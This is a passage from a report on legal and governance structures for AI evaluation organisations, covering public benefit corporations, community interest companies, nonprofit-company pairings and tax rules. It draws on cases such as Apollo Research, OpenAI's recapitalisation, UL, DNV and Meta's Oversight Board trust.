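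Section 366 requires the company to give shareholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual results and an assessment of success. The board chooses the objectives and standards itself. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it, though its charter or bylaws may require both.

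Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company may sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2 per cent. According to a textbook on the open-access platform H2O, Delaware law sets no minimum holding for shareholders of an ordinary corporation who sue on its behalf. A small shareholder therefore has more difficulty enforcing a PBC's balancing duty than the usual duties of directors.

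Delaware has made it easier to change status. In 2014 a company needed 90 per cent shareholder approval to become a PBC. The heading of section 363 in Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) shows that some amendments and mergers still required special votes that year. Today section 363 only stops a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a PBC or into a company that becomes one. Under section 368, the PBC rules do not otherwise affect ordinary companies.

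A PBC can now become an ordinary company by amending its charter, which normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the voting shares. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all 19 PBCs that had been publicly traded by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Only four required a larger majority to end PBC status or change the stated benefit. Thirteen of the other 15 required a larger majority to change other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. Dammann also found that companies with more experienced law firms made stronger commitments to their stated benefit.

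xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed how quietly a company can drop the status, under Nevada's similar law. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and ended that status in May 2024. A year later, MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts, Musk's own lawyer was still describing it as a public benefit corporation.

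### Why the public cannot enforce the benefit

Suppose a PBC evaluator promises accurate public information about AI risks, then leaves serious faults out of its reports. Users and insurers who relied on the reports cannot sue under the PBC law, and the attorney general who supervises charities has no equivalent role over a PBC that holds no charitable assets. An investor with 2 per cent of the shares can sue, but may not want to if leniency is winning the evaluator more clients. A researcher with 0.5 per cent who wants to sue must be joined by colleagues or investors who hold another 1.5 per cent.

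A company can partly correct this by selling or giving shares to a foundation that supports its mission. The foundation must start with more than 2 per cent of the shares, because later investment rounds will reduce its stake. If the company holds two rounds and each leaves new investors with a fifth of the shares, the foundation needs about 3.1 per cent at the start to end with 2 per cent. The charter could also require the foundation's consent before the company changes its stated benefit.

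Michael Dorff, a law professor who has written a book on PBCs, describes benefit corporation laws as "good reinforcement tools but not good enforcement tools". Joo (2026) agrees in *A Response to Becoming a Public Benefit Corporation by Michael Dorff*, but is less optimistic than Dorff about what this means for the laws, and thinks that at best they help companies that already want to behave responsibly. Weiss doubts that directors need even that help. Courts rarely second-guess directors of ordinary companies who spend money on safety, provided they can plausibly link the spending to long-term value. An evaluator's directors could easily make that link, since its business depends on its reputation.

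The form does not seem to put companies at much of a disadvantage either. Dorff and two co-authors found that venture capital funds invest in PBCs, and suggest that the status may be a secondary factor in the funds' decisions. Staples and Sharma (2026), in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, compared California companies formed in 2012 and 2013. In 2025, 18 of 99 benefit corporations (18 per cent) and 34 of 138 ordinary corporations (25 per cent) were still active, a difference that was not statistically significant.

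Survival rates were low in both groups, with most companies no longer active after 12 or 13 years, although an inactive registration does not always mean that a business has closed. This matters to auditors because California's AB 1405 requires them to keep supporting records for at least ten years. A new evaluator should arrange for somebody else to hold its records if it fails.

### Whether benefit corporations publish their reports

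Most American states that recognise benefit corporations, of which Delaware's PBC is one version, require them to publish annual reports on the benefit. Many companies have ignored the requirement. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) describes a July 2014 search for reports from 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Only eight of the 100 that were still active had a report. Murray had expected between 30 and 60 per cent to have one.

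Some of the others may have been close to shutting down. Twenty-four had no website, and 22 of those did not answer messages. Excluding those 22 would raise the rate only to about 10 per cent. One company said it had not written a report because it had no revenue yet, but the law has no such exception. Murray blames learning costs, small budgets and weak enforcement, and notes that customers cannot sue even when a company admits it has no report.

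Later evidence is no more encouraging. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, checked the websites of 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. The excellent reports came from companies that had already focused on social responsibility or held certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that rates companies on their social and environmental performance. NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle* found that more than two dozen of New Hampshire's roughly five dozen benefit corporations were well past the deadline for their first report. The state's list included pizza shops and convenience stores, and hardly any of the companies had mentioned a social purpose when they incorporated, so some owners may have chosen the form by mistake.

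These findings may not apply to a specialist evaluator whose clients and donors ask about its mission, but they show that the duty to report has little effect when nobody checks. Outsiders cannot measure compliance in Delaware, because its PBCs report only to shareholders and, as the Grunin Center found, the state has no comprehensive public list of them. The Minnesota Secretary of State posts the reports it receives on a web page, *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025).

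Legal advice to start-ups can also encourage thin reports. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting*, a law firm's guide, recommends that early-stage companies keep their first reports simple and "minimally scoped for compliance". That is sensible for most small businesses, but an evaluator asks other companies to open their records, so it will look odd if it keeps its own mission report private. Its charter could require an annual public report listing its largest sources of income, the evaluations it completed and any that a client stopped it from publishing.

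### The British community interest company

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company whose main purpose is to benefit a community rather than to make private profit. The British government's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* explains that a CIC can sign contracts, own assets and borrow like any other company. A CIC differs from a PBC in that the law limits what its owners can take out.

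The main limit on a CIC is the asset lock. *Community interest companies*, a guide from the accountancy body ICAEW, explains that a CIC may not transfer assets for less than their market value unless the recipient is another asset-locked body or the transfer benefits the community. When a CIC closes, any surplus must go to another asset-locked body, such as a charity.

Dividends are also capped. The law firm Gaby Hardwicke puts the cap at 35 per cent of each year's distributable profits, with no right to carry unused dividends forward. A CIC with £400,000 of distributable profits could pay its shareholders up to £140,000. If it paid only £40,000, it could not add the other £100,000 to the next year's dividend. The owners cannot avoid these limits by turning the CIC into an ordinary company, because it can stop being a CIC only by closing or becoming a charity.

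A public regulator also supervises CICs. Each CIC reports on the benefit it provided, how it involved its stakeholders and what it paid its directors (Regulator of Community Interest Companies, *Thinking of funding a CIC*, 2018). The regulator generally takes what the law firm Burges Salmon (2019) calls a "light touch" approach, and it is unlikely to notice if a technical evaluation was too lenient.

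| Feature | Ordinary Delaware company | Delaware PBC | British CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any lawful business | Business that balances profit with a named benefit | Benefit to a community |
| Special cap on dividends | None | None | 35% of distributable profits each year |
| Report on the purpose | None | To shareholders every two years | To the regulator every year |
| Who can enforce the purpose | Nobody, unless a contract or the charter provides for it | Holders of at least 2% of the shares | The regulator |
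| How the owners can end the commitment | Not applicable | Charter amendment | Closing or becoming a charity |
| Surplus assets on closure | To shareholders | To shareholders | To another asset-locked body |

A CIC would suit a British evaluator that expects steady fees and modest growth. It would appeal much less to venture investors, whose profit depends on the value of their shares. Donors would not receive the tax relief they get for gifts to a charity. The form limits what shareholders can take out but does not restrict who can own shares, so a developer could own shares in a CIC that audited it. Founders can avoid this by choosing a CIC limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders.

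British law does not let the owners remove the dividend cap or the rule on closure. An American PBC could copy both into its charter, but later shareholders could vote to remove them unless the charter gave an outsider a veto.

### Moving charitable work into a company

A charity cannot simply issue shares and carry on. As Dorff told Engadget, a nonprofit's assets "must remain dedicated to the purpose of the nonprofit". Delaware's ban on mergers between nonprofits and PBCs closes one shortcut. Founders who want a company therefore normally create a new one and have it buy what it needs:

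1. The nonprofit's directors who have no stake in the new company take charge of the sale.
2. They list the nonprofit's software, test questions, data, contracts and name, and agree with the company which of these it will buy.
3. An independent valuer sets a fair price, and the company pays it.
4. The nonprofit checks its grant agreements. If a donor gave money for a particular purpose, it asks the donor to approve a change or take the money back.
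5. It notifies the state attorney general where the law requires this, most often when a charity sells most of its assets. The attorney general may object to the price or the terms.
6. It spends the proceeds and its remaining funds on its original purpose, or gives them to another charity and closes.

If the project belongs to a fiscal sponsor, the sponsor owns the assets, so it must approve the sale and receive the payment.

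Setting the price is the hardest part. The founders run the project and will own part of the buyer, so they gain from a low valuation. If the buyer underpays, tax law may treat the difference as an improper benefit to insiders. An independent valuer helps, but the valuation cannot include the staff.

Suppose a valuer prices a nonprofit evaluator's software and test questions at $600,000. The new company pays that amount, hires all the researchers and soon raises money at a valuation of $20 million. Most of the difference reflects the team and its prospects, which donations helped to build. The sale may be lawful, but donors could reasonably feel that their money had started somebody else's business. The nonprofit can reduce the problem by also charging for its name and reputation, or by taking part of the price in shares.

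### Apollo Research's change of form

Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation in January 2026. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and that it expected it would be "hard to serve this demand at scale as a non-profit". It thought that safety research and tools were far behind what advanced AI required, and that a company could grow faster. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and wanted to help shape it.

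Apollo Research bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at an outside firm's valuation, but its announcement did not give the figure, so outsiders cannot compare the price with the value investors put on the company. Apollo said publicly in 2023 that it might become a PBC, and says it was open about this with the foundations that funded it. Early warning does not replace consent where a grant requires it, but it lets donors attach conditions before they pay.

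Apollo raised a seed round, a start-up's first substantial investment, to pay for product development. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more money than Apollo wanted to take. Philanthropy still funds some of Apollo's governance work and research.

Apollo set up a separate product team to build tools that monitor and control AI agents, starting with coding agents. It planned to sell these first to companies at the forefront of developing or using agents, and later to a wider market. Some early customers could therefore be developers whose models Apollo evaluates. Having a separate team can keep salespeople out of evaluations, but both teams belong to one company, and a large product contract would matter to all its shareholders. The separation also would not exempt Apollo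 from California's ban on auditing its own work.

Apollo also reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for mission directors. These directors are independent of the company and its funders and have a special mandate to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI development.

In January, Apollo was still working on further governance rules and had not decided exactly how the nonprofit would continue. It suggested that the remaining money might support the field of evaluations, the scientific study of scheming, and policy work on losing control of AI. Apollo did not explain in the announcement who appoints mission directors or who can remove them, although the directors' independence largely depends on this.

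### How much a mission director can do

One mission director on a board of three holds a third of the votes, as would two on a board of six. If Apollo filled its fourth and fifth seats before appointing a second mission director to the sixth, the share would fall to a quarter and then a fifth. The other directors could outvote the mission directors at every stage. A mission director could still ask questions, see board papers and resign in public, and a public resignation would hurt a company that depends on being trusted.

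Weiss identifies two reasons why such directors may achieve less than their formal powers suggest. Investors and business partners control money and computing that a start-up needs, so even a director devoted to the public interest may give way if the company would otherwise fail. Outsiders also tend to know less about the business than its founders do. At an evaluator, for example, a mission director who sees only a quarterly summary would be unlikely to learn that a client had asked staff to soften a paragraph.

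The remedy for both is to give the mission director specific powers. The charter could require the director's consent before the company ends its PBC status, sells a large block of shares to a developer, or relaxes its rules on conflicts and publication. It could also let the director read draft reports and client contracts. Someone other than the investors should choose the director's successor, because otherwise the investors could wait for the term to end and appoint someone friendlier.

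Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the Future of Life Institute describes as five people with no financial stake in the company who gain the right over time to select a majority of its directors. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. A small evaluator may not need such a trust, but it could give an outside charity or professional body the power to appoint one director.

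### Luthien's faster conversion

Luthien, a small AI safety group building products for users of coding agents, followed Apollo in becoming a PBC in early 2026, but for more practical reasons. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up programme that accepts only for-profit companies. It also found grants too slow for its market and was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status.

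Luthien had less to transfer than Apollo. Its founders had signed agreements that assigned their intellectual property directly to the new company, so it saw no need for a purchase or valuation. That works if the founders owned everything they assigned, but the nonprofit might have a claim to any software funded by grants it received. Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with each grant separately.

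Luthien's charter lets an outside "Mission Guardian" elect a mission director, but the company deferred the appointment and set no deadline. Its founders hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects the mission from investors, but not from the founders, who could use the same votes to end PBC status if their plans changed. Apollo's single mission director has fewer votes but is independent of the people running the company.

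### OpenAI and the power of attorneys general

State officials can obtain concessions when a nonprofit gives up part of its control over a business, as OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025 shows. In December 2024 OpenAI had proposed turning its profit-making arm into a PBC that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated, and OpenAI agreed to 20 conditions before they decided not to object to the recapitalisation.

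Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, which the group had opposed. The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, who must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model. The nonprofit received 26 per cent of the shares, worth about $130 billion, whereas earlier reports had suggested about $30 billion. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes of control or mission.

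The agreement has weaknesses, and the group points out that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board at the time. But the attorneys general achieved more than Musk, an early donor to OpenAI who sued to undo the restructuring. *How Mission-Driven Corporations Are Reshaping Corporate Governance* (Escobar, 2026) reports that a federal jury rejected his suit on procedural grounds.

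A small evaluator is unlikely to get the scrutiny OpenAI did. The Grunin Center attributes that attention partly to OpenAI's size and visibility, and warns that smaller companies that drift from their missions may not be held accountable. An attorney general's office with few staff may never look closely at a $600,000 software sale. Founders who want others to trust the price could publish the valuation.

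### Whether evaluations need a company to grow

Apollo's claim that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand depends on what customers want. Evaluations of frontier models require skilled people and access to the models more than capital. If four developers each released a model every two months, evaluators would have 24 releases a year to test. If each release took one person ten months to test, the work would occupy 20 people. At AVERI's budgeted cost per person, that would be about $9.3 million a year. METR reported about $71 million in donor commitments in six months, so a nonprofit can raise enough money for work on this scale.

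More thorough audits could take several times as many people. The need to recruit them is a better argument for being a company, which can offer shares to make up for lower salaries. But shares in an evaluator may turn out to be worth little, whereas donations can pay for higher salaries now.

A nonprofit that exceeded the tax limits on selling confidential audits could pay corporate tax on its surplus and keep growing. It would still have to fund that growth with fees, loans and non-deductible gifts.

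The claim is much stronger for Apollo's monitoring product. Thousands of businesses might use such a tool, but the company must pay engineers and sales staff long before most of those customers sign up. Donors have little reason to subsidise software for commercial customers, and the IRS may regard the work as routine product development. Apollo could have left its evaluations in a nonprofit and put only the product in a company, but it would then have needed two boards and an agreement on sharing staff and research.

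## Pairing a nonprofit with a company

A paired structure lets donors fund an evaluator's research while clients or investors pay for its products and confidential audits. It also requires two boards, two sets of accounts and rules for moving money between them. AI evaluators have little experience with this structure, but product testers and ship inspectors have used it for years. Meta has built a related structure for reviewing its own decisions.

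### Four ways to connect the halves

The simplest pair is a nonprofit that owns a company:

Clients pay fees → the company pays tax, then a dividend → the nonprofit spends it on research

The nonprofit uses its votes as a shareholder to elect the company's directors, and each organisation employs its own staff. If the company needs capital, it can sell some shares to investors while the nonprofit keeps most of the votes.

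In a second arrangement, neither half owns the other and a contract connects them:

The nonprofit licenses its tests → the company uses them for clients → the company pays a licence fee

The nonprofit and the company have separate boards, and the nonprofit has no vote in the company. The nonprofit can refuse to renew the licence, but it cannot stop the company from changing direction or selling itself to a developer. People with roles in both organisations often link them more closely than the contract does. A founder may sit on both boards, or researchers may divide their week between the two employers. Outsiders may find these ties hard to see.

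A foundation can also control a whole commercial group, an arrangement that is common in northern Europe:

Clients pay the group → the group pays dividends → the foundation makes grants

The foundation's main job is to own the group. It elects the group's directors and needs only a small staff, because the inspectors and auditors work for the commercial companies.

The fourth arrangement uses a trust to hold money for an independent body:

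A company gives money → trustees hold it → the independent body spends it

No one holds voting shares in the trust, so power lies with the people who appoint its trustees and those who can add money to it. The independent body hires its own staff. This arrangement protects money the company has already given but does not guarantee more.

### Keeping boards, prices and pay separate

A nonprofit needs to do more than register a company to protect its tax exemption. The IRS generally treats a subsidiary's business as separate if the subsidiary has a real business purpose and the nonprofit does not run it from day to day. If the nonprofit's managers negotiated every audit contract and paid the company's bills from the nonprofit's account, the IRS could treat the audits as the nonprofit's work. The nonprofit and the company therefore need their own boards, bank accounts, contracts and records.

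In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Example Is Lesson for Nonprofit Tandem Entity Formation* (2024), the lawyer Jesse Finfrock sets out the main rules for pairing a nonprofit with a company, a structure some specialists call a tandem entity. A charity may not provide assets to the company, or otherwise benefit its investors, without receiving at least fair market value. Finfrock recommends that the two organisations have separate lawyers from the first negotiations, that they use outside valuers if staff will receive shares, and that each board include directors with no conflicting interest.

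An evaluator's most valuable assets are hard to price. Suppose donors spent $2 million on a library of confidential test questions that the company wants to use. The library may be worth much more than that to a company that can sell audits based on it, or almost nothing once developers have trained their models on similar material. The nonprofit could estimate what an unrelated company would pay for a one-year licence, and do so again at each renewal.

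Bloomberg Law warns that the interests of the nonprofit and the company will diverge if the nonprofit's staff earn less than the company's, particularly if the company grants shares. The nonprofit could give its researchers some of those shares, but they would then profit when the company won a contract from a developer whose models they evaluate.

Shares in the company also count towards the legal limit on pay for people who control the nonprofit. A chief executive who receives a $250,000 salary from the nonprofit and $300,000 of shares from the company must be able to justify $550,000 as reasonable pay. The limit continues to apply for five years after someone leaves a controlling position.

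### Tax on money that moves between the halves

A US company cannot deduct the dividends it pays from its taxable profit, but a nonprofit normally pays no tax on the dividends it receives. The company can usually deduct rent, royalties and interest, and the nonprofit usually receives these free of tax too. Without a further rule, a nonprofit could avoid all tax on its subsidiary's profit by charging the subsidiary large royalties.

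Section 512(b)(13) of the tax code closes that gap. A nonprofit that controls more than half of a company pays tax on rent, royalties and interest from the company to the extent that these payments reduce the company's profit from business unrelated to the nonprofit's purpose. Confidential compliance audits would probably count as unrelated, while published evaluations that advance the nonprofit's research might not.

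| Payment to the nonprofit | Can the company deduct it? | Does the nonprofit pay tax on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend | No | Normally no |
| Rent, royalties or interest, if the nonprofit controls more than half of the company | Yes | Yes, to the extent that it reduces profit from unrelated business |
| Rent, royalties or interest, if it controls half or less | Yes | Normally no |

Suppose a wholly owned audit company makes $1 million before tax. If it pays a dividend, it first owes $210,000 in corporate tax, and the nonprofit receives $790,000. If it pays the whole $1 million as a royalty, the company owes no tax but the nonprofit owes $210,000, so the nonprofit still keeps $790,000. A nonprofit that owned half of the company or less could normally keep the full $1 million royalty, provided it was a fair price for what the nonprofit licensed to the company.

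British law is more generous because it lets a company owned by a charity deduct the profits it donates to that charity. A subsidiary that makes £1 million in profit and donates all of it may owe no corporation tax, but it then has little money left to invest, and the charity may have to lend it some.

American nonprofits face another difficulty if the company succeeds, because dividends count towards a charity's total support but not its public support. A nonprofit with $2 million from small donors and $20 million in dividends would have public support of about 9 per cent, too little for the one-third test or its fallback. It would also have too much investment income for the alternative test, so it would become a private foundation if this continued.

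Section 4943 generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to a combined 20 per cent of a company's voting shares, or 35 per cent if an unrelated party controls the company. A foundation that exceeds the limit owes a tax of 10 per cent of the value of the excess shares, and 200 per cent if it still does not sell them. A nonprofit that relied on its subsidiary's profits might therefore have to sell most of the subsidiary.

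The limit does not apply to a business substantially related to the foundation's exempt purpose. Since 2018, a foundation has also been able to own all of a company if it did not buy the shares, the company gives all its profits to charity, and the foundation meets tests of independence. An evaluator's founders should ask a tax lawyer about these exceptions before the dividends become large, because the founders may have no other way to keep control.

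### How UL divided itself

Underwriters' Laboratories (UL), whose claim to tax exemption failed in 1943, shows how a pair can develop over decades. It began in 1894 as part of a nonprofit that tested electrical equipment, and for more than a century a nonprofit did both the research and the paid testing. According to UL Solutions' *Prospectus Supplement* (2025), the group incorporated a company in 2008, and the nonprofit transferred its testing, inspection and certification business to the company in 2012. In 2021 the nonprofit moved its safety standards work into a second nonprofit. The company took the name UL Solutions in 2022.

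The group now has three layers. UL Research Institutes, whose legal name is still Underwriters Laboratories Inc., is at the top. It mainly does safety research and publishes the results, and the IRS recognises it as a 501(c)(3) public charity. It is the only member of UL Standards & Engagement, a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation that writes safety standards. UL Standards & Engagement controls UL Solutions, a tax-paying company that sells testing and certification. The limit on private foundations' business holdings does not affect the group's shares in UL Solutions, because a 501(c)(4) organisation owns them.

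UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. The nonprofit sold shares then and twice more by the end of 2025, at rising prices. Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance* contains the figures:

| Date | Shares sold | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 38.9 million | $28 |
| September 2024 | 23.0 million | $49 |
| December 2025 | 14.4 million | $78 |

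UL Standards & Engagement received about $3.2 billion from these sales after costs. The shares already belonged to the nonprofit, so UL Solutions received none of the money and the listing did not finance its growth.

The nonprofit kept control by holding shares that carry ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one. In March 2026 it owned about 62 per cent of the company and held 94.1 per cent of the votes, according to UL Solutions' *Proxy Statement*. It may name four of the 12 directors, and its votes decide the election of the rest. The company also needs the nonprofit's written consent to enter a major new line of business, merge with another company or hire a different chief executive.

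These powers weaken with time. The nonprofit's extra votes end in April 2031, or sooner if it holds fewer than about 56.4 million of its high-vote shares. After that it may name only two directors, and only one if its votes fall below 20 per cent. Before the extra votes end, it could sell shares until it held 28 per cent of the company and still cast almost 80 per cent of the votes, based on the share numbers of March 2026.

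UL Solutions and the nonprofits also do business with each other. In 2025 UL Solutions paid $22 million so that it and its customers could use the nonprofits' library of standards. It charged the nonprofits about $3 million for office support, laboratory work, facilities and staff benefits, and it also rents office space to them. The company's audit committee reviews new transactions with the nonprofits and asks whether an unrelated party would have agreed to similar terms, but most of the existing agreements are older than this policy.

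Market prices make some transactions easier to check. secwatch.observer's *UL Solutions to acquire Worldly Holdings for $350M* (2026) reports that UL Solutions agreed in November 2026 to buy back 1.64 million shares from the nonprofit for $130 million. The price per share was the average market price over the previous five trading days, less 2 per cent. An unlisted evaluator has no market price and would need a valuer.

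The boards are less separate than the accounts. In December 2025 one person chaired both UL Solutions and UL Standards & Engagement, and three other directors of the company were trustees of UL Research Institutes. UL Solutions counts all four as independent under the stock exchange's rules. Those rules mainly concern ties to the company and its management, so a director who represents the parent can still qualify. The directors whom the nonprofit did not choose hold some meetings without the other four, where they can discuss conflicts between the company and the nonprofit side.

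UL Solutions owns the UL mark that appears on certified products, and the nonprofits use it under free licences. If the nonprofit sold control of the company, the buyer would also get the name that consumers trust. UL Solutions warns investors in its prospectus that such a private sale is possible, and that the nonprofit might time it to suit its need for funds. An AI evaluator could avoid transferring its name in such a sale by having its nonprofit own the name and license it to the company, with a right to withdraw the licence if a developer bought the company.

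### Foundations that own inspection companies

DNV and Lloyd's Register both grew out of ship inspection and now belong to foundations. Norwegian marine insurers set up Det Norske Veritas in 1864 to judge the condition of ships. The foundation of the same name controls the DNV group, which inspects ships and energy equipment and certifies companies' management systems. After a merger in 2013, an outside investor held a little over a third of the group, but the foundation bought that stake in 2017 and became the sole owner again. Sole ownership avoids pressure from outside shareholders, but the group must fund its growth from profits or borrowing.

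Lloyd's Register dates from 1760. Since 2012 its owner has been the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that makes grants for research and education in engineering safety. The group's profits help pay for those grants.

A foundation that owns an auditing business can still sell part of it. In 2021 Lloyd's Register sold the division that audited companies' management systems to a fund run by Goldman Sachs. The division, which now trades as LRQA, did the work in the group closest to certifying an AI developer's policies and procedures. Clients who had chosen a charity-owned auditor now had one owned by a private investment fund. Founders who want foundation ownership to last should limit such sales in the foundation's own rules.

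| | UL | DNV | Lloyd's Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nonprofit with a majority of shares and 94% of votes | Foundation, as sole owner | Charitable foundation |
| Outside shareholders | Yes, through the stock exchange | None since 2017 | None in the parent group |
| What the nonprofit side does | Research and safety standards | Holds and oversees the group | Grants for research and education |

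### How foundation-owned companies perform

Most research on this form of ownership comes from Denmark, where foundations control large companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose studied companies on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange and found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as others. Economists might expect them to do badly, since nobody on the foundation's board profits personally from overseeing them.

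Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Those are useful qualities in an auditor that must keep its records for ten years and may need to outlast a dispute with a large client. But a company that seldom replaces its managers may also be slow to remove one who has become too close to clients.

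Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, whose contract-failure theory explains why customers might trust nonprofits, studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). They found better financial results where the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. They suggest that distance makes the board think more like an owner and less like a manager. UL's boards overlap, so it lacks the separation associated with better results in this study, although UL Solutions also has outside shareholders who watch its results.

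This research measured profits, debt and survival but not honesty, and an auditor could be stable and profitable because it pleased its clients. Danish foundations also work under a dedicated law and a public supervisor, and many received their companies from founders who had already made them successful. Still, the studies weaken the objection that a foundation-owned company must be badly run.

### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

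Meta's Oversight Board is a test of whether a company can fund an independent body without controlling it. Meta set up a $130 million trust for the board in 2019. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and pays its members. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take the money back if it dislikes the board's decisions.

Meta still has influence over the trustees and board members. Under the board's charter, Meta appoints the trustees, who formally appoint the members. Meta also chose the first co-chairs and helped them select the other early members. The trustees owe legal duties to the trust, which gives them some protection from pressure, but an evaluator would be better protected if a university or professional body chose its trustees.

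The larger weakness is that the money runs out. Meta added another $150 million in 2022. A board that expects its money to run out in two years has more reason to please the donor than one with enough for ten years.

An AI evaluator that spends $10 million a year would need a trust of about $250 million to continue indefinitely, if the investments earned 4 per cent above inflation. About $100 million would keep it independent for ten years if investment returns kept up with rising costs. Several developers could share that cost and agree to refill the trust when it fell to five years' spending, whatever the evaluator had published. Without such a rule, the trust would only delay the evaluator's dependence on its donors.

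### Humane Intelligence and the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation

Two AI evaluation organisations, a nonprofit and a PBC, share the name Humane Intelligence. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, stepped down as chief executive of the nonprofit in 2025 and formed the PBC, according to Humane Intelligence's *Our History & Milestones*. The nonprofit appointed Mala Kumar as interim director and continued operating. This looks more like a founder's departure than the creation of a parent and subsidiary.

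The Humane Intelligence nonprofit and the PBC paired with it do work similar enough that a client could confuse them. The nonprofit designs and runs evaluations of AI systems in the settings where they are used, as a paid service, according to its website. The PBC builds "inclusive infrastructure for Generative AI evaluation", according to Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury*. If the two bid for the same contracts, they would be competing with each other, which Bloomberg Law warns paired organisations against.

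A third body, the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, shares people with the PBC. Chowdhury, Uma Kalkar and their two co-authors all listed the foundation as an affiliation on their 2026 proposal for a central fund to pay IVOs, and Chowdhury and Kalkar also listed the PBC. These affiliations don't show that either body owns, funds or controls the other. The foundation's name doesn't establish its legal form either, because American organisations with any of several legal forms can call themselves foundations.

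The overlap matters because the PBC could gain from that fund if it became an IVO or supplied tools to one. The authors made their affiliations public, and their argument may still be right. A legislator considering it would want to know who appoints the foundation's directors, whether the foundation pays the PBC for anything, and who owns the methods the two develop.

Kalkar and colleagues write that evaluators' bias should be expected and managed, and that organisational separation alone is not enough protection. The foundation could apply this standard to their own overlapping roles by publishing its agreements with the PBC and requiring Chowdhury and Kalkar to leave the room when it decides anything that affects the company's income.

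### Which half should audit

Having a nonprofit audit AI developers while its company sells products appeals to readers of the audits because no investor owns a share of the auditor, but money from the products still reaches the auditor. Suppose the nonprofit receives $5 million a year in donations and owns the company outright. One developer spends $4 million on the company's software, and a quarter of that becomes after-tax profit, which the company pays to the nonprofit. The developer then supplies $1 million of the nonprofit's $6 million income, or about 17 per cent, without paying it a fee. This exceeds the 15 per cent that accountants often treat as a warning sign.

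If a company designs a safeguard and a separate nonprofit audits it, the arrangement may technically satisfy California's ban on auditors checking their own work. The state's broader conflict-of-interest rule would still apply, and a parent that audits its subsidiary's product has a clear conflict. Accounting firms that sell stakes to outside investors usually split so that licensed accountants keep control of the audits, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, keeps its consultants in an affiliate. An AI evaluator can copy either structure, but readers will still ask whether the two entities share profits.

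If the company does the auditing, the nonprofit can do research and write standards, as at UL. This suits American tax law much better, because a charity that does confidential audits for developers endangers its tax exemption. But the audit team must then also satisfy any other owners of the company. Capping investors' returns, as OpenAI once did, may not help much. Weiss points out that shareholders can also profit from dealings between a start-up and their other businesses, which a cap does not limit. An evaluator can avoid having outside investors in the auditing company altogether, since audits need less capital than software does.

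In this version, the nonprofit could write a standard that brings its subsidiary business. If the standard required a new annual test, for example, the subsidiary would be well placed to sell it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO cannot credibly certify its own methods, and a parent's approval of its subsidiary's methods deserves similar doubt. The parent could let rival auditors use the standard on equal terms and give people from outside the group a majority on the committee that writes it.

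For most evaluators, it is therefore better to publish research through the nonprofit and conduct confidential audits through a taxable company that the nonprofit owns. It is best for a third organisation, owned by neither, to sell products to the developers they assess. If the evaluator cannot afford to give up the product income, it should at least refuse to audit the product's customers.

### When a parent lives on its subsidiary's profits

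A nonprofit that owns an auditing company may need the company's profits to pay its researchers, and those profits depend on keeping clients. The nonprofit is then in much the same position as an ordinary owner, except that the money goes to a better cause. Sincere belief in that cause could even make a lenient audit easier to excuse.

UL Solutions warns its investors about conflict in the other direction. It says the parent's research might have "negative implications" for some customers or their products, and the parent's standards might force customers to redesign products. Those customers might then take actions that hurt the company's business. The warning confirms that a parent which does its research properly can cost its subsidiary money, but it is not evidence that UL's researchers have held anything back.

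Two things make this less of a problem for UL. UL Solutions has more than 80,000 customers, so few of them could hurt the group by leaving. The nonprofits also held $6.55 billion of investments at the end of 2025. At 4 per cent a year, those would yield about $262 million, roughly four times the dividends the nonprofit would receive from UL Solutions at the 2025 rate. But the nonprofit's remaining shares in UL Solutions were worth about $9.7 billion at the price of the December sale, more than those investments, so it still has a strong interest in the company's success.

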